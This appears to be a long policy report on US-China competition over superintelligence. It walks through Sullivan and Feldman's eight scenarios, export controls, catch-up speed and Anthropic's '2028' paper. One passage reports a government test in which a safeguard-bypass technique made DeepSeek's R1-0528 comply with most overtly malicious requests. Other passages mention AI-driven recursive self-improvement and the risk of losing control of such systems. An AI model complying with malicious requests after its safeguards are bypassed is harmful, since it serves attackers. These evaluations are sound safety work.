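# US-China Competition over Superintelligence: Scenarios for Fast and Slow Catch-Up

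## The three questions behind the scenarios

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Adam Segal calls the present order bipolar. American developers produced forty notable models in 2024, Chinese developers fifteen and European developers three. As of May 2025, the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of the processing power available for AI, and China had about 15 per cent. Specialists call the chips, data centres and electricity behind AI "compute", and the most capable systems at a given time "the frontier".

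Much of the rivalry concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans across nearly all cognitive work. Nobody has built it yet, and researchers disagree about whether anyone can soon. Strategists disagree about how long the first country to build it would remain the only one to have it. Governments have to make expensive decisions anyway. American officials must decide how strict to make export controls, which are legal limits on selling advanced chips, chipmaking tools or model access to another country. They must also decide how much public money and authority to devote to frontier research and how much to getting existing AI into use.

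### A complaint about hidden assumptions

Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman proposed a way to organise this uncertainty in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay published in *Foreign Affairs* on 27 January 2026. Sullivan was US National Security Advisor from January 2021 to January 2025 and now teaches at the Harvard Kennedy School. Feldman is a law student at Yale who earlier built AI tools for the State Department, the Federal Reserve and the Department of Defense. According to his Just Security author page, he also planned to spend a summer at the consultancy WestExec Advisors and on OpenAI's legal policy team, which is relevant when reading his views on the AI industry.

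Sullivan and Feldman complain that every confident argument about AI policy rests on an unstated guess about the future. An adviser who wants the government to put frontier research first is assuming that breakthroughs build on one another and that rivals will struggle to reproduce them. An adviser who prefers to spend on diffusion, meaning the spread and everyday use of AI through an economy, an army or foreign markets, often assumes that rivals will copy the breakthroughs whatever Washington does. The two can argue about budgets without noticing that they really disagree about how hard copying is, a question that evidence can help answer. Sullivan and Feldman warn that a strategy built on a wrong guess will waste resources and that the United States could lose its lead as a result.

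*US-China Competition over Superintelligence* is written for US policymakers, so it defines success as national security, broad prosperity and democratic values at home and among allies, along with a continuing advantage over China. A strategist in Beijing could use the same method but would have to rebuild the scenarios, starting with a question about what the Americans are doing.

### Is superintelligence attainable?

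The scheme begins with the technology itself. Either AI progress accelerates toward superintelligence, or it levels off for an extended period.

Sullivan and Feldman define superintelligence as AI that far outpaces humans and is also capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round. Segal requires only that the AI surpass human intelligence across all fields. The difference matters because a system could outperform people at nearly everything but improve only slowly from there, for instance because compute was scarce, and the scheme has no separate place for that case.

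They call the alternative "bounded and jagged" intelligence. It is bounded because progress runs into limits, "at least for a while", and jagged because ability is uneven. A system may be superb at mathematics or coding and still struggle with judgment, creativity or some physical tasks. AI of this kind could still have large scientific, economic and military uses. Because the limits may be temporary, the answer also depends on how far ahead one is planning. AI might look bounded over ten years but not over thirty.

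How much it makes sense to spend on frontier AI depends on whether superintelligence is within reach. If it is, even a narrow lead could be decisive, and very heavy spending makes sense. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. If AI's abilities are instead limited and uneven across tasks, unlimited spending on a few giant projects is harder to justify than the simpler course of getting good systems into wide use.

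### How fast can a rival copy a breakthrough?

The next uncertainty is catch-up speed, meaning how quickly a rival can reproduce an important advance by an American company. Sullivan and Feldman again consider two possibilities, that catching up is easy or that it is hard.

Catch-up is easy if rivals have cheap ways to get the same result. They might steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which would let them run it. They might also find clever ways to train on older hardware, or use distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one so that it acquires similar abilities. Under these conditions, a country can do well as a fast follower, letting others make the breakthroughs and then quickly reproducing them.

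Catch-up is hard if building a model took proprietary hardware, unusual datasets, experienced teams and a large supply of talent, because a rival who copies the software still lacks these. Sullivan and Feldman also allow for structural obstacles that nobody can foresee. A government has more reason to protect the inputs and know-how that let one advance lead to the next if copying is hard than if it is easy, in which case the contest is largely over whose systems other countries adopt.

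People measure a follower's distance from the leader in two ways that are easy to confuse. The lag is the time between the leader reaching a capability and the follower matching it. The capability gap is the difference in their measured ability on the same date. The gap can grow while the lag stays the same. Suppose a girl reaches every height exactly two years after her older brother did. While he grows six centimetres a year, he is twelve centimetres taller than she is. After he has grown nine centimetres a year for two years, he is eighteen centimetres taller.

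Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models on this index by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's comparison of countries, which starts in 2023, put Chinese models an average of seven months behind American ones, with a range of four to fourteen months.

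The lag measures how long the leader's advantage lasts, and the gap measures how much more capable the leader is during that time. If the leader's progress speeds up, the gap can widen each year even while the lag stays at seven months, so tracking only the lag would miss the change.

### Is China racing?

The last question is whether China intends to race, meaning to commit resources to reaching the frontier first rather than to applying and spreading existing AI. If it races, it funds enormous training runs and competing laboratories. Otherwise, it concentrates on adoption at home and exports abroad, and imitates American advances once they appear.

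Sullivan and Feldman do not assume that Beijing has one coherent plan. They write that different Chinese institutions may pursue different goals, but that the country's behaviour as a whole will still roughly fit one pattern or the other. They focus on China because it is America's main competitor at the frontier today, and they would revise the scheme if another contender emerged.

This question is hard to settle by watching product launches. In the scenario where China is not racing, its developers still occasionally produce a large model to signal progress and to spur the United States into concentrating on the frontier. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, launched on 16 November 2026, among that month's new frontier models, but the launch is consistent with both answers. Spending, chip use and the goals that officials set for laboratories would be better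 evidence, though outsiders see less of them.

### The eight futures

Each question has two answers, so there are eight combinations, which Sullivan and Feldman number World One to World Eight. Superintelligence arrives only in Worlds One to Four.

| World | AI progress | Catch-up | China | In one line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | An all-out contest to reach and secure the frontier first |
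| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | The United States stands alone at the top |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Superintelligence spreads quickly to many hands |
| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | The United States leads alone, but only briefly |
| Five | Bounded and jagged | Hard | Racing | A long, grinding contest in research and industry |
| Six | Bounded and jagged | Hard | Not racing | A comfortable American lead, with time to work on safety and shared prosperity |
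| Seven | Bounded and jagged | Easy | Racing | A race to get systems adopted around the world before the rival's |
| Eight | Bounded and jagged | Easy | Not racing | AI resembles earlier technologies such as 5G, and wide deployment decides who gains |

Changing a single answer can reverse a recommendation. Worlds Five and Seven differ only in how hard copying is. In World Five, Sullivan and Feldman think export controls are still valuable for slowing China down. In World Seven, they expect secrecy to achieve little and suggest the United States might do better to publish or widely license safe versions of its key systems.

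They acknowledge that the table simplifies, since each axis is really a spectrum. Catch-up may be only somewhat hard, and China may invest in frontier research without going all out. They suggest thinking in probabilities along each axis. Partial Chinese investment, for example, raises the odds that China follows closely behind the United States or even unexpectedly draws level. More axes are also possible. If superintelligence comes clearly within reach, they would replace the question of whether it is attainable with the question of whether it will be beneficial or dangerous. That is a major question to defer, since people who fear losing control of superintelligence would put it first.

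Policy can also change the answers, at least slightly. Tighter export controls, for example, make catching up harder. Beijing's decision to race or hold back will depend partly on how fast it expects AI to progress and how hard it expects catching up to be, so the three questions are not independent and the eight worlds are not equally likely. If Chinese leaders conclude that copying will be slow, racing will look better to them relative to waiting. An American policy meant to keep catch-up hard could therefore push China into the race.

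Washington's influence is mostly indirect, because the US government does not own the leading laboratories or set their targets. It works through research grants, tax credits, permits, immigration rules and its own purchasing, and officials also shape investors' expectations. Most of the initiative is private, as the spending figures show. Segal puts federal spending on non-defence AI research at roughly $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, against more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024.

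### AI capability in late 2026

By November 2026, some hard evidence supported the half of the table that contains superintelligence. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard, with 65 points (PYMNTS, *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*). More telling is a study by METR, an independent research organisation. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI speeds up AI development. METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its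 own development?*). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but that the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit a bottleneck. Leaders of the laboratories also treat superintelligence as a practical matter. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far it may exceed human ability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). That would be a form of restraint agreement, a deal in which rivals jointly limit or slow frontier development. The evidence still has serious weaknesses. METR studied only one company, where human researchers remain in control of the work, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative,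 so outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion. METR saw no significant bottleneck for the next twelve months but was not confident of that. Faster benchmark gains are also compatible with jagged AI, if they come mostly in the kinds of work that benchmarks measure well. Segal reports that many leaders of frontier laboratories expect performance to keep rising predictably with model size, data and compute, which could bring superintelligence within three to five years. Other AI researchers are more sceptical, and Segal thinks further progress will take different types of models and new breakthroughs.

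## Four futures in which superintelligence arrives

Sullivan and Feldman give each of the four worlds with superintelligence a few paragraphs, mostly of advice to Washington, so the reader has to infer some of the steps between events.

### World One: hard to copy, China racing

In World One, both governments believe that whoever builds superintelligence first will keep the advantage for a long time, and both commit all the resources they can to building it. Sullivan and Feldman liken this competition to something between an arms race and a space race. One danger is that Beijing wins. Another is that both countries, in their hurry, deploy systems that nobody can control, or that their autonomous systems interact in ways that start a conflict neither country wanted.

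In PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S. & the AI Race* (2026), a February interview, Sullivan described the prize as not quite "winner take all" but "winner take a heck of a lot". He said that the heads of major American laboratories believe this, but did not say that he believed it himself.

The most drastic measure on the list is a "Manhattan Project 2.0", named after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. The government would put public resources into frontier AI, coordinate closely with the companies and impose secrecy like that of a weapons programme. It might need new legal powers or wider use of the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Sullivan and Feldman say only that Washington might have to consider this, and they do not propose it in the other three worlds.

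Officials would also have to choose between one organisation and several. A single project is easier to guard, while competing laboratories can try different approaches at once and may get a result sooner. Pooling every chip in one place is probably fastest if a bigger version of an existing system will do, but if nobody knows which approach will work, a single project could commit all the chips to the wrong one.

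A Manhattan Project for AI would probably contribute legal authority more than money. The government could, for example, give the project first claim on chips and electricity, issue quick permits for power plants, and protect it against spies. Private investment in AI is already far larger than federal research spending, and Segal quotes OpenAI researchers who find it plausible that private spending on advanced AI exceeds the military research budgets of nearly every country. Sullivan told PBS that the government led the way on nuclear weapons, space and the internet but is "in the passenger seat" on AI.

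Washington would also tighten export controls "to the limits of enforceability" at every layer of the semiconductor supply chain, with allies helping to block other routes into China. Enforcement already looks difficult. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026), Sullivan told a forum in October that China makes only about 4 per cent as many chips as Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, but that smuggling and remote access raise its effective share to nearly 40 per cent. If he is right, about nine tenths of China's effective supply comes from outside its own factories, so better enforcement could reduce that supply substantially, though past enforcement has let much of it through. His figure is a spoken estimate, and an article in Foreign Affairs puts Chinese companies' share of global AI compute at only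 around 10 per cent. Part of the difference may be that a company renting a chip in a foreign data centre can use it without controlling it.

China can also retaliate. According to the law and national security publication Lawfare, China refines roughly 90 per cent of the world's rare earths and leads in batteries, power generation and robotics, none of which American export controls can restrict. *The Tech High Ground* (Sullivan, 2026) points out that Beijing has already cut off supplies of processed rare earths and magnets during trade disputes.

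In that article Sullivan still defends the policy he calls "small yard, high fence", which means restricting only a few sensitive technologies but restricting them tightly. Controlling every layer of the chip supply chain would restrict far more technologies. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* instead recommends restricting fewer technologies and relying less on controls as a strategy. That advice is riskiest in World One, where delaying a rival by a few months could decide who reaches superintelligence first.

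If the United States develops superintelligence first, it must decide whether to stop anyone else from doing the same. Sullivan and Feldman do not say how it would stop them. The means could range from tighter export controls to sabotage or military force, and the harsher ones could start a war. Chinese leaders can anticipate this decision. If they expect the United States to block them permanently, they have a reason to act before it develops superintelligence and little reason to trust a promise of restraint.

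Washington would also need plans for the other outcomes. If Beijing reaches superintelligence first, Washington would need to limit the harm. If both reach it, they will need clear guardrails and ways to communicate, and they will have to keep it away from rogue states and groups outside any government's control.

### When catch-up becomes impossible

Some people think a lead in superintelligence would never close, because once recursive self-improvement begins, the leader's better systems would speed up its research and a rival with weaker systems would fall further behind. Sullivan and Feldman treat this as the most extreme case of hard catch-up and do not assume it will happen.

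In an ordinary version of World One, China might match each American advance after a long lag, such as two years. In the limiting case, the lag keeps growing, say from two years for one advance to three for the next and five for the one after. Catch-up could also become impossible for a political reason if the leader used a two-year head start to block the follower, even though the technology alone would have let the follower catch up.

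The limiting case, in which the country that comes second stays second for ever, changes which risks are worth taking. When second place means only two bad years, it makes sense to spend something on defences and to accept a safety pause of a few months. But if second place is permanent, a pause looks reckless, and breaking a restraint agreement could win everything. Much of the advice for World One, including the talks with Beijing and the plans for a Chinese victory, assumes that second place is survivable.

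The essay does not appear to have drawn a direct published reply, but Sullivan's later article, *The Tech High Ground*, is in tension with World One. In it, Sullivan calls the idea of a race to a finish line misleading and writes that "this contest has no end date", whereas World One has something very like a finish line. The two don't contradict each other outright, since World One is one of eight possibilities and not his forecast, but they would lead to very different budgets. A government that followed the article would divide its effort among chips, batteries, biotechnology and factories, while one that was sure it lived in World One would put as much as it could into AI.

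*America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, goes further and denies that any single threshold in AI confers a decisive advantage. If that is right, no one could put a date on "arriving first", and all four futures would unfold more gradually than their descriptions suggest.

### World Two: hard to copy, China not racing

In this future, China puts its money into applying AI, and American companies reach superintelligence with nobody close behind. Sullivan and Feldman think that even if Beijing had put some of its money into frontier AI, the difficulty of copying would almost guarantee that only the United States had superintelligence. Washington would then have to work out how to use its lead and how to keep it.

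Research spending would have to stay high enough to reach superintelligence, but a Manhattan Project would probably be unnecessary. The government would protect model weights, compute and key researchers, and stop Chinese buyers from acquiring the intellectual property of failed AI companies. It would give allies and partners secure access to American systems but try to prevent the technology from spreading further.

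This world also eases some of the domestic pressure on American politicians. Sebastian Mallaby argues in *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"* that they are trying to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation alive, and that these goals conflict. With China far behind, they could give more attention to the public. Sullivan and Feldman suggest sensible regulation and a new social contract, by which they mean sharing the gains widely and helping society cope with the disruption.

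The main danger is that one country would hold so much power. Other governments would wonder whether the United States meant to lead responsibly or to serve itself, so Washington would have to build an international order they trusted. Sullivan and Feldman compare this with the task the United States faced in 1945, but expect it to be far harder today.

The comparison with 1945 offers little comfort. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) notes that the American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted only four years and that a dangerous arms race followed. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy put the chance of disaster at between one in three and even. The only wartime use of atomic bombs came while just one country had them. But the United States did not use its monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from building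 a bomb, so the history does not show that a country with a monopoly will try to keep it by force.

In World Two, unlike in World One, the United States could unilaterally slow down to let safety research keep up, but the size of its lead limits how long it could do so. If China is two years behind and keeps advancing during a six-month American pause, the lead shrinks to eighteen months. The same pause would use up the entire six-month lead that Sullivan estimated in October 2026, as The Harvard Crimson reported. A pause would shrink the lead less if China advances mainly by copying, because it would soon run out of new things to copy.

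Sullivan and Feldman think China would probably "flip into racing mode overnight" once the United States had superintelligence. China would still be short of chips, data centres and experienced teams, so the United States would start the new race far ahead. But it is hard to see why Beijing would wait so long, since American companies publish test scores and release products, and outside researchers report on their progress. World Two could happen only if Chinese leaders missed these signs or ignored them.

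### World Three: easy to copy, China racing

In the scenario Sullivan and Feldman call all-out proliferation, one laboratory makes a breakthrough, a rival reproduces it within months, and superintelligence soon spreads widely. They worry most that rogue states or non-state groups will get hold of it. Since Washington cannot expect to contain the technology, it has to prepare for attacks by strengthening its computer networks, infrastructure, armed forces and defences against biological weapons.

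Sullivan and Feldman argue that breakthroughs are worth funding even if others will copy them, because a country that lets someone else go first is exposed until it catches up, however briefly. They favour racing defensively, which means keeping research spending high and answering each new capability with new protections.

The protection a short lead provides depends on the speed of progress. Suppose China matches every American advance after three months. If capability doubles once a year, American systems are about 19 per cent more capable than Chinese ones. If it doubles every month, they are eight times as capable. A very fast World Three could therefore feel like World One to whoever was behind, even though copying was easy. Defenders also need time to use their lead. Three months may be enough to repair important software but not to rebuild a power grid.

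Paying for all this would be difficult. A single national champion would add little security, because rivals would soon copy whatever it built. Private laboratories would struggle to raise money, because investors do not like to fund products that become cheap commodities within months. Sullivan and Feldman expect many of these firms to fail, and think those with better business models will outperform those with better AI models. They still want high research spending but do not say who would pay for it. World Three might need more public money than World One, where a company could hope to profit from its lead for years.

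#### Why the value of export controls depends on the reason for easy copying

If copying is easy because China has built a good alternative to American chips and the systems around them, American chip controls become essentially useless. The two countries then compete over whose systems the rest of the world uses.

If copying is easy because of theft, distillation or the rapid spread of new algorithms, Sullivan and Feldman think that chip controls can still delay China, although the case for them is weaker than in other scenarios. China would still need chips to run a copied model. According to the article in Foreign Affairs, American companies have roughly 70 per cent of the world's AI compute, seven times the Chinese share, and answering customers' requests takes an enormous amount of compute. With a seventh of the compute, China could run about a seventh as many copies of the same model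 at the same speed. That is a serious handicap if the copies are doing the work of scientists, engineers or soldiers.

A shortage of chips would not hamper a terrorist group much, because designing one dangerous virus might take only a few copies of a model, and no plausible chip control would prevent that. Chip controls therefore do more to slow China's economy and army than to reduce the danger that makes World Three frightening. If distillation is the problem, restricting access to the models is a more direct answer, and Lawfare notes that American export controls now cover models as well as chips.

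Sullivan told PBS that American laboratories regard distillation as a big problem, and he called the idea that following is easy "totally credible". In the same interview, he argued for keeping the chip controls. The two positions are consistent as long as China remains short of chips.

#### Is a deal really easier in World Three?

Sullivan and Feldman consider a restraint agreement plausible in World One but fragile, because the countries distrust each other, cannot easily check compliance and could gain a lot by cheating. They also expect a deal to be hard to enforce in World Three, but think awareness of the greater danger could make it more viable.

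The short lead a country would gain by cheating in World Three is a better argument for their conclusion than fear. If rivals can copy any advance within three months, a country that cheats gains a three-month lead, rather than the two-year lead it would gain if copying took two years. Countries therefore have less temptation to cheat, and less to lose by trusting a country that does.

Easy copying also makes a deal harder to police. Inspectors have only a few large sites to watch if superintelligence requires huge data centres and rare expertise, but a secret project is much easier to hide if a small team can build it with older chips or stolen weights. Sullivan told PBS that missiles and warheads are far easier to count than AI capability is to measure, and the gap would be even wider in World Three. A deal between two governments would also achieve less if a dozen others could go ahead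 without them.

In World Three, the United States and China would have more reason to agree to keep superintelligence away from terrorists and rogue states, since both countries would be targets. An agreement to slow their own development would not clearly be easier to reach, because cheating would bring less reward but would also be harder to detect.

Diplomacy has produced modest results so far. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans would keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan told PBS that even this "relatively low hanging fruit" took nearly a year to negotiate. According to The Harvard Crimson, by October 2026 he did not think China was ready for an agreement on the pace of frontier AI development, although he expected the two countries to need some kind of diplomacy eventually. Trump and his advisers also have doubts. They argue that China might promise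 restraint, break its word and use the time to pull ahead, as the NPR correspondent Emily Feng explains in Kelly and Feng (2026), *With AI, what's more important for the U.S. — winning or safety?*.

Others are more hopeful. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) present an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, whose AI Futures Project has published a plan for a slowdown that includes an agreement between the United States and China. Kokotajlo proposes this plan but does not present it as a prediction.

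### World Four: easy to copy, China not racing

The United States reaches superintelligence alone, but others can follow quickly once they try. Sullivan and Feldman call the result a "fleeting unipolar window". The danger is that the United States wastes the window, or that its breakthrough sets off the proliferation of World Three.

If nobody else is racing and everyone can copy an American breakthrough, that breakthrough could put superintelligence within everyone's reach. The American decision whether to pursue it is therefore unusually important. Sullivan and Feldman accept that the case for holding back is somewhat stronger here, especially if it would prevent all-out proliferation. They still consider holding back risky, because China could be racing in secret or another country or company could get ahead.

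If the United States continues development, it could use its brief lead to block others from reaching the frontier or to strengthen its own and its allies' defences, with safeguards against loss of control. Blocking looks like the weaker choice because World Four assumes that many others could reproduce the breakthrough, so Washington would have to monitor and restrain all of them for as long as the policy lasted. Better defences would remain useful after the lead ended. But a few months would be too short to build them from nothing, so the government would have to prepare them before the breakthrough, when it could not be sure it was in World Four.

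China, meanwhile, would try to commoditise American advances by turning distinctive, expensive products into cheap ones that many suppliers offer. It would export low-cost AI and combine it with robots. Ylli Bajraktari, who runs a think tank on American technological competitiveness, said at the Harvard forum that China had already done this with 5G, drones and solar panels. His summary, in The Harvard Crimson, was that China acquires a technology by whatever means, builds it at home on a large scale, then sells it very cheaply abroad.

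AI shows signs of the same pattern. Developers around the world have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times and built over 180,000 other models from them, according to The Cipher Brief. These downloads suggest that a "good enough" product at a low price can spread widely, though they don't show how much people use a model or what anyone earns from it.

Sullivan and Feldman want the United States to invest in robotics and advanced manufacturing and to get its systems into foreign markets first. This may be the hardest part of their advice to follow. China accounted for 54 per cent of the world's industrial robot installations in 2024, according to International Federation of Robotics figures cited by The Cipher Brief. A lead of a few months in AI would not give the United States enough time to build the factories it lacks.

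### The four worlds compared

Sullivan and Feldman do not address every entry in this comparison, so those marked with an asterisk are inferences from what they write about other worlds.

| | World One | World Two | World Three | World Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier spending | Extremely high, perhaps a Manhattan Project | High, without an emergency mobilisation | High, for defensive reasons | High, or deliberately held back |
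| Secrecy | Close to that of a weapons programme | Strong protection for weights, compute and talent | Little lasting benefit* | A short delay at best* |
| Export controls | As tight as officials can enforce | Worth keeping to protect the lead* | Useless if China has its own chips, otherwise a way to gain time | Same as in World Three* |
| Diffusion | Less urgent than protecting the frontier | Selective, for allies and partners | A global contest if chip controls fail | Urgent, before cheap Chinese systems take hold |
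| Restraint agreement | Valuable but fragile | Unnecessary at first, since the United States can slow down alone | Hard to enforce, perhaps more viable | Unilateral delay is possible but risky |

### How one world turns into another

The quickest way to move between these worlds is for China to start racing, since a country's intentions can change overnight, much faster than the years it takes to change its supply of chips. World Two becomes World One, or World Four becomes World Three, as soon as Beijing decides that superintelligence is close and worth having.

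Washington could start a race by mistake. Officials might think they are in World One and launch a Manhattan Project when China has been concentrating on everyday uses of AI. Chinese leaders would then have good reason to read the project as a bid for dominance and start racing. That would put the officials in World One, and they could easily conclude that they had been right all along.

Talk of a race might by itself push in the same direction. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how American technology companies invoked a race with China to argue for military partnerships and lighter regulation. It concludes that the story may misrepresent China's priorities and appears to be undermining international cooperation. The article does not show that the rhetoric has changed Chinese policy, and some people who talk about a race sincerely believe there is one.

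Catch-up speed usually changes more slowly. World One drifts towards World Three as China's chip industry improves. An issue brief from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) sets out the sceptics' argument that if the major advances are ten or more years away, China will probably be able to make its own chips by then. In that case, export controls would have cost American companies revenue and hastened Chinese self-sufficiency. If superintelligence comes within a few years, the same controls could matter a great deal. Sullivan disputes the claim that the controls hasten self-sufficiency, since Beijing had made a domestic chip industry a top priority before they existed.

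Stealing a model can speed up catch-up in a day, but perhaps only for that model. The thief still lacks the teams and data to build a successor, though a stolen system that can do AI research may help with that. Catch-up can also slow if a laboratory keeps its best model for internal use, because rivals then have no outputs to distil. This could turn World Three back into World One for a while.

The scheme has no axis for American intentions. It assumes that the United States is at or near the frontier and classifies futures by what China is doing. Yet *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a sign that the US government has not consistently raced either, namely Washington's decision to let Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. In Kelly and Feng, Feng describes the same tension, saying that the White House wants to beat China but also sells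 it the hardware. Such sales make catch-up easier whatever Beijing intends, so American trade policy could move the world from One towards Three without a new Chinese breakthrough.

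## The view that the United States can secure a lasting lead

Refusing to sell advanced chips to China should make it harder for China to catch up, so some strategists conclude that Washington can largely decide how long the American lead lasts. They also think it has only a few years to widen that lead. The fullest recent statement of this view is *2028* (2026), a policy paper published on 14 May by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It appeared during Donald Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating export controls (The Decoder, *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*).

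### What a lead would be for

Anthropic expects "transformative" AI by 2028, which it pictures as a "country of geniuses in a data center". It argues that the political system in which such AI first appears will shape the rules for everyone else. Repressive governments have always been limited by their need for large numbers of people to watch and punish others, and AI could take over that work. Anthropic also expects the leading country to gain a military advantage quickly, because an army could within weeks start using a new ability to find software flaws or coordinate drones.

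A lead might also make AI development safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an early version of this argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected recursive self-improvement to cause an "intelligence explosion", a burst of very fast progress, and thought the leader might need a six-month delay during it to make sure its systems were safe. As with the pause in World Two, the leader could delay that long and stay ahead with a two-year lead, but not with a two-month one.

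But a national lead does not give any one company room to slow down. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI compete with each other, and a company that paused for six months would fall behind its American rivals no matter how large the country's lead over China was. Someone, presumably the government, would have to make them all slow down together.

Anthropic adds that a close race pushes companies to release models before testing them properly and makes governments reluctant to regulate. It reports that only three of thirteen leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for American comparison models. These figures are evidence that Chinese safety practice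 was weaker, but not that the close race was the cause.

Aschenbrenner also thought a lead would make diplomacy possible. He dismissed a treaty between evenly matched rivals as fanciful, since both would be tempted to cheat. But once it was clear that the United States would win, he argued, it could offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in exchange for safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence. Anthropic likewise believes that talks with China on safety will go best when the American lead is large.

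### Why compute might keep China behind

Anthropic concedes that China has talented researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, but argues that it lacks compute, which Washington can influence. Tarun Chhabra, speaking for Anthropic at a Senate hearing in December 2025, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap (Chhabra (2025)).

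*Why America Wins* is the AI Futures Project's 2025 defence of its scenario *AI 2027*, in which China stays three to six months behind through 2028. The project estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of global compute in 2024 and China about 15 per cent, which matches Segal's figures, and it expected little change through 2027. It cited reports that Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies in 2025, and estimated that sanctions made compute about 60 per cent more expensive for them. On those figures, Chinese companies would be buying a little less than a sixth as much compute as American ones.

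Despite a five-to-one advantage in compute, America would lead by only a few months because no American company has all of America's chips. Google had about 15 per cent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI between 5 and 10 per cent and DeepSeek barely 1 per cent. In the scenario, Beijing starts to pool its chips in 2026 and gathers 10 per cent of the world's compute in one national project. The leading American company has 15 to 20 per cent, only 1.5 to 2 times as much. National shares are therefore a weaker guide to the race than they seem, and a Chinese decision to pool chips could matter as much as a new chip factory.

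A shortage of money also holds Chinese laboratories back. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Chan noted that Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. This spending gap makes a lasting American lead more plausible, but it also means that export controls are not the only reason for the lead.

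The argument depends heavily on timing. The AI Futures Project thought China might make large numbers of its own advanced chips by the early 2030s if enforcement of US controls stayed mediocre, and by the late 2030s if the United States enforced them strictly and extended them to key equipment. It accepted that China would be in a strong position if the intelligence explosion did not come until the 2030s, because China would by then have more chips and could use its large supply of electricity.

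### How a compute lead could compound

China could make up for a shortage of chips by finding better algorithms, which get more capability out of the same hardware. Anthropic replies that finding better algorithms also takes compute. Researchers have to test their ideas by running experiments, so a laboratory with more chips can test more ideas and will probably find more that work. A lead in compute therefore also produces a lead in algorithms, and recursive self-improvement would strengthen this effect.

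A lead in compute could widen if it also speeds up algorithmic progress. Suppose the leader has five times as much compute as the follower. If both improve their algorithms at the same rate, the leader's overall advantage stays at five to one. But if the leader's extra experiments let it double the efficiency of its algorithms every year, while the follower needs two years, then after four years the leader's algorithms have become sixteen times as efficient and the follower's four times, and the overall advantage has grown to twenty to one.

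The lead can keep growing only if the leader keeps its discoveries secret. If the follower learns about each one six months later, its algorithms are never more than six months behind, and the leader's overall advantage levels off at about seven to one. The AI Futures Project expects a lot of leakage, because researchers change jobs, companies publish papers, and a rival can learn a lot by talking to a model. In its scenario, the United States has a lead that lasts but compounds little. Anthropic hopes for a lead that keeps growing, which would require much better secrecy as well as more chips.

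The AI Futures Project gives another reason to think compute matters more than people. It modelled a research workforce a thousand times larger, consisting of AI systems that each matched the best human researchers, and found that progress became only 25 times faster because the researchers had to wait for compute. It concluded that having two to four times as much talent would barely help China. That may understate the effect, because if research speed rises as a fixed power of the number of researchers, the same result implies that four times as many could work up to 1.9 times as fast. The Project also doubts that China has such an advantage, since American laboratories recruit worldwide.

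### Two versions of 2028

Anthropic divides the competition into four fronts. Intelligence concerns which country has the most capable models, domestic adoption concerns which uses AI best at home, and global distribution concerns whose AI systems the rest of the world uses. The fourth, resilience, concerns which countries stay politically stable while AI transforms their economies, and the paper says little about it. Anthropic considers intelligence the most important front but warns that a country with slightly weaker models could still come out ahead by using them better and selling them more cheaply.

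In the future that Anthropic wants, the United States has tightened its controls, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and widening their lead. China does not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. American AI runs much of the world economy, while Chinese companies have customers only in a few autocracies. The American lead attracts allies and talented researchers, who help extend it.

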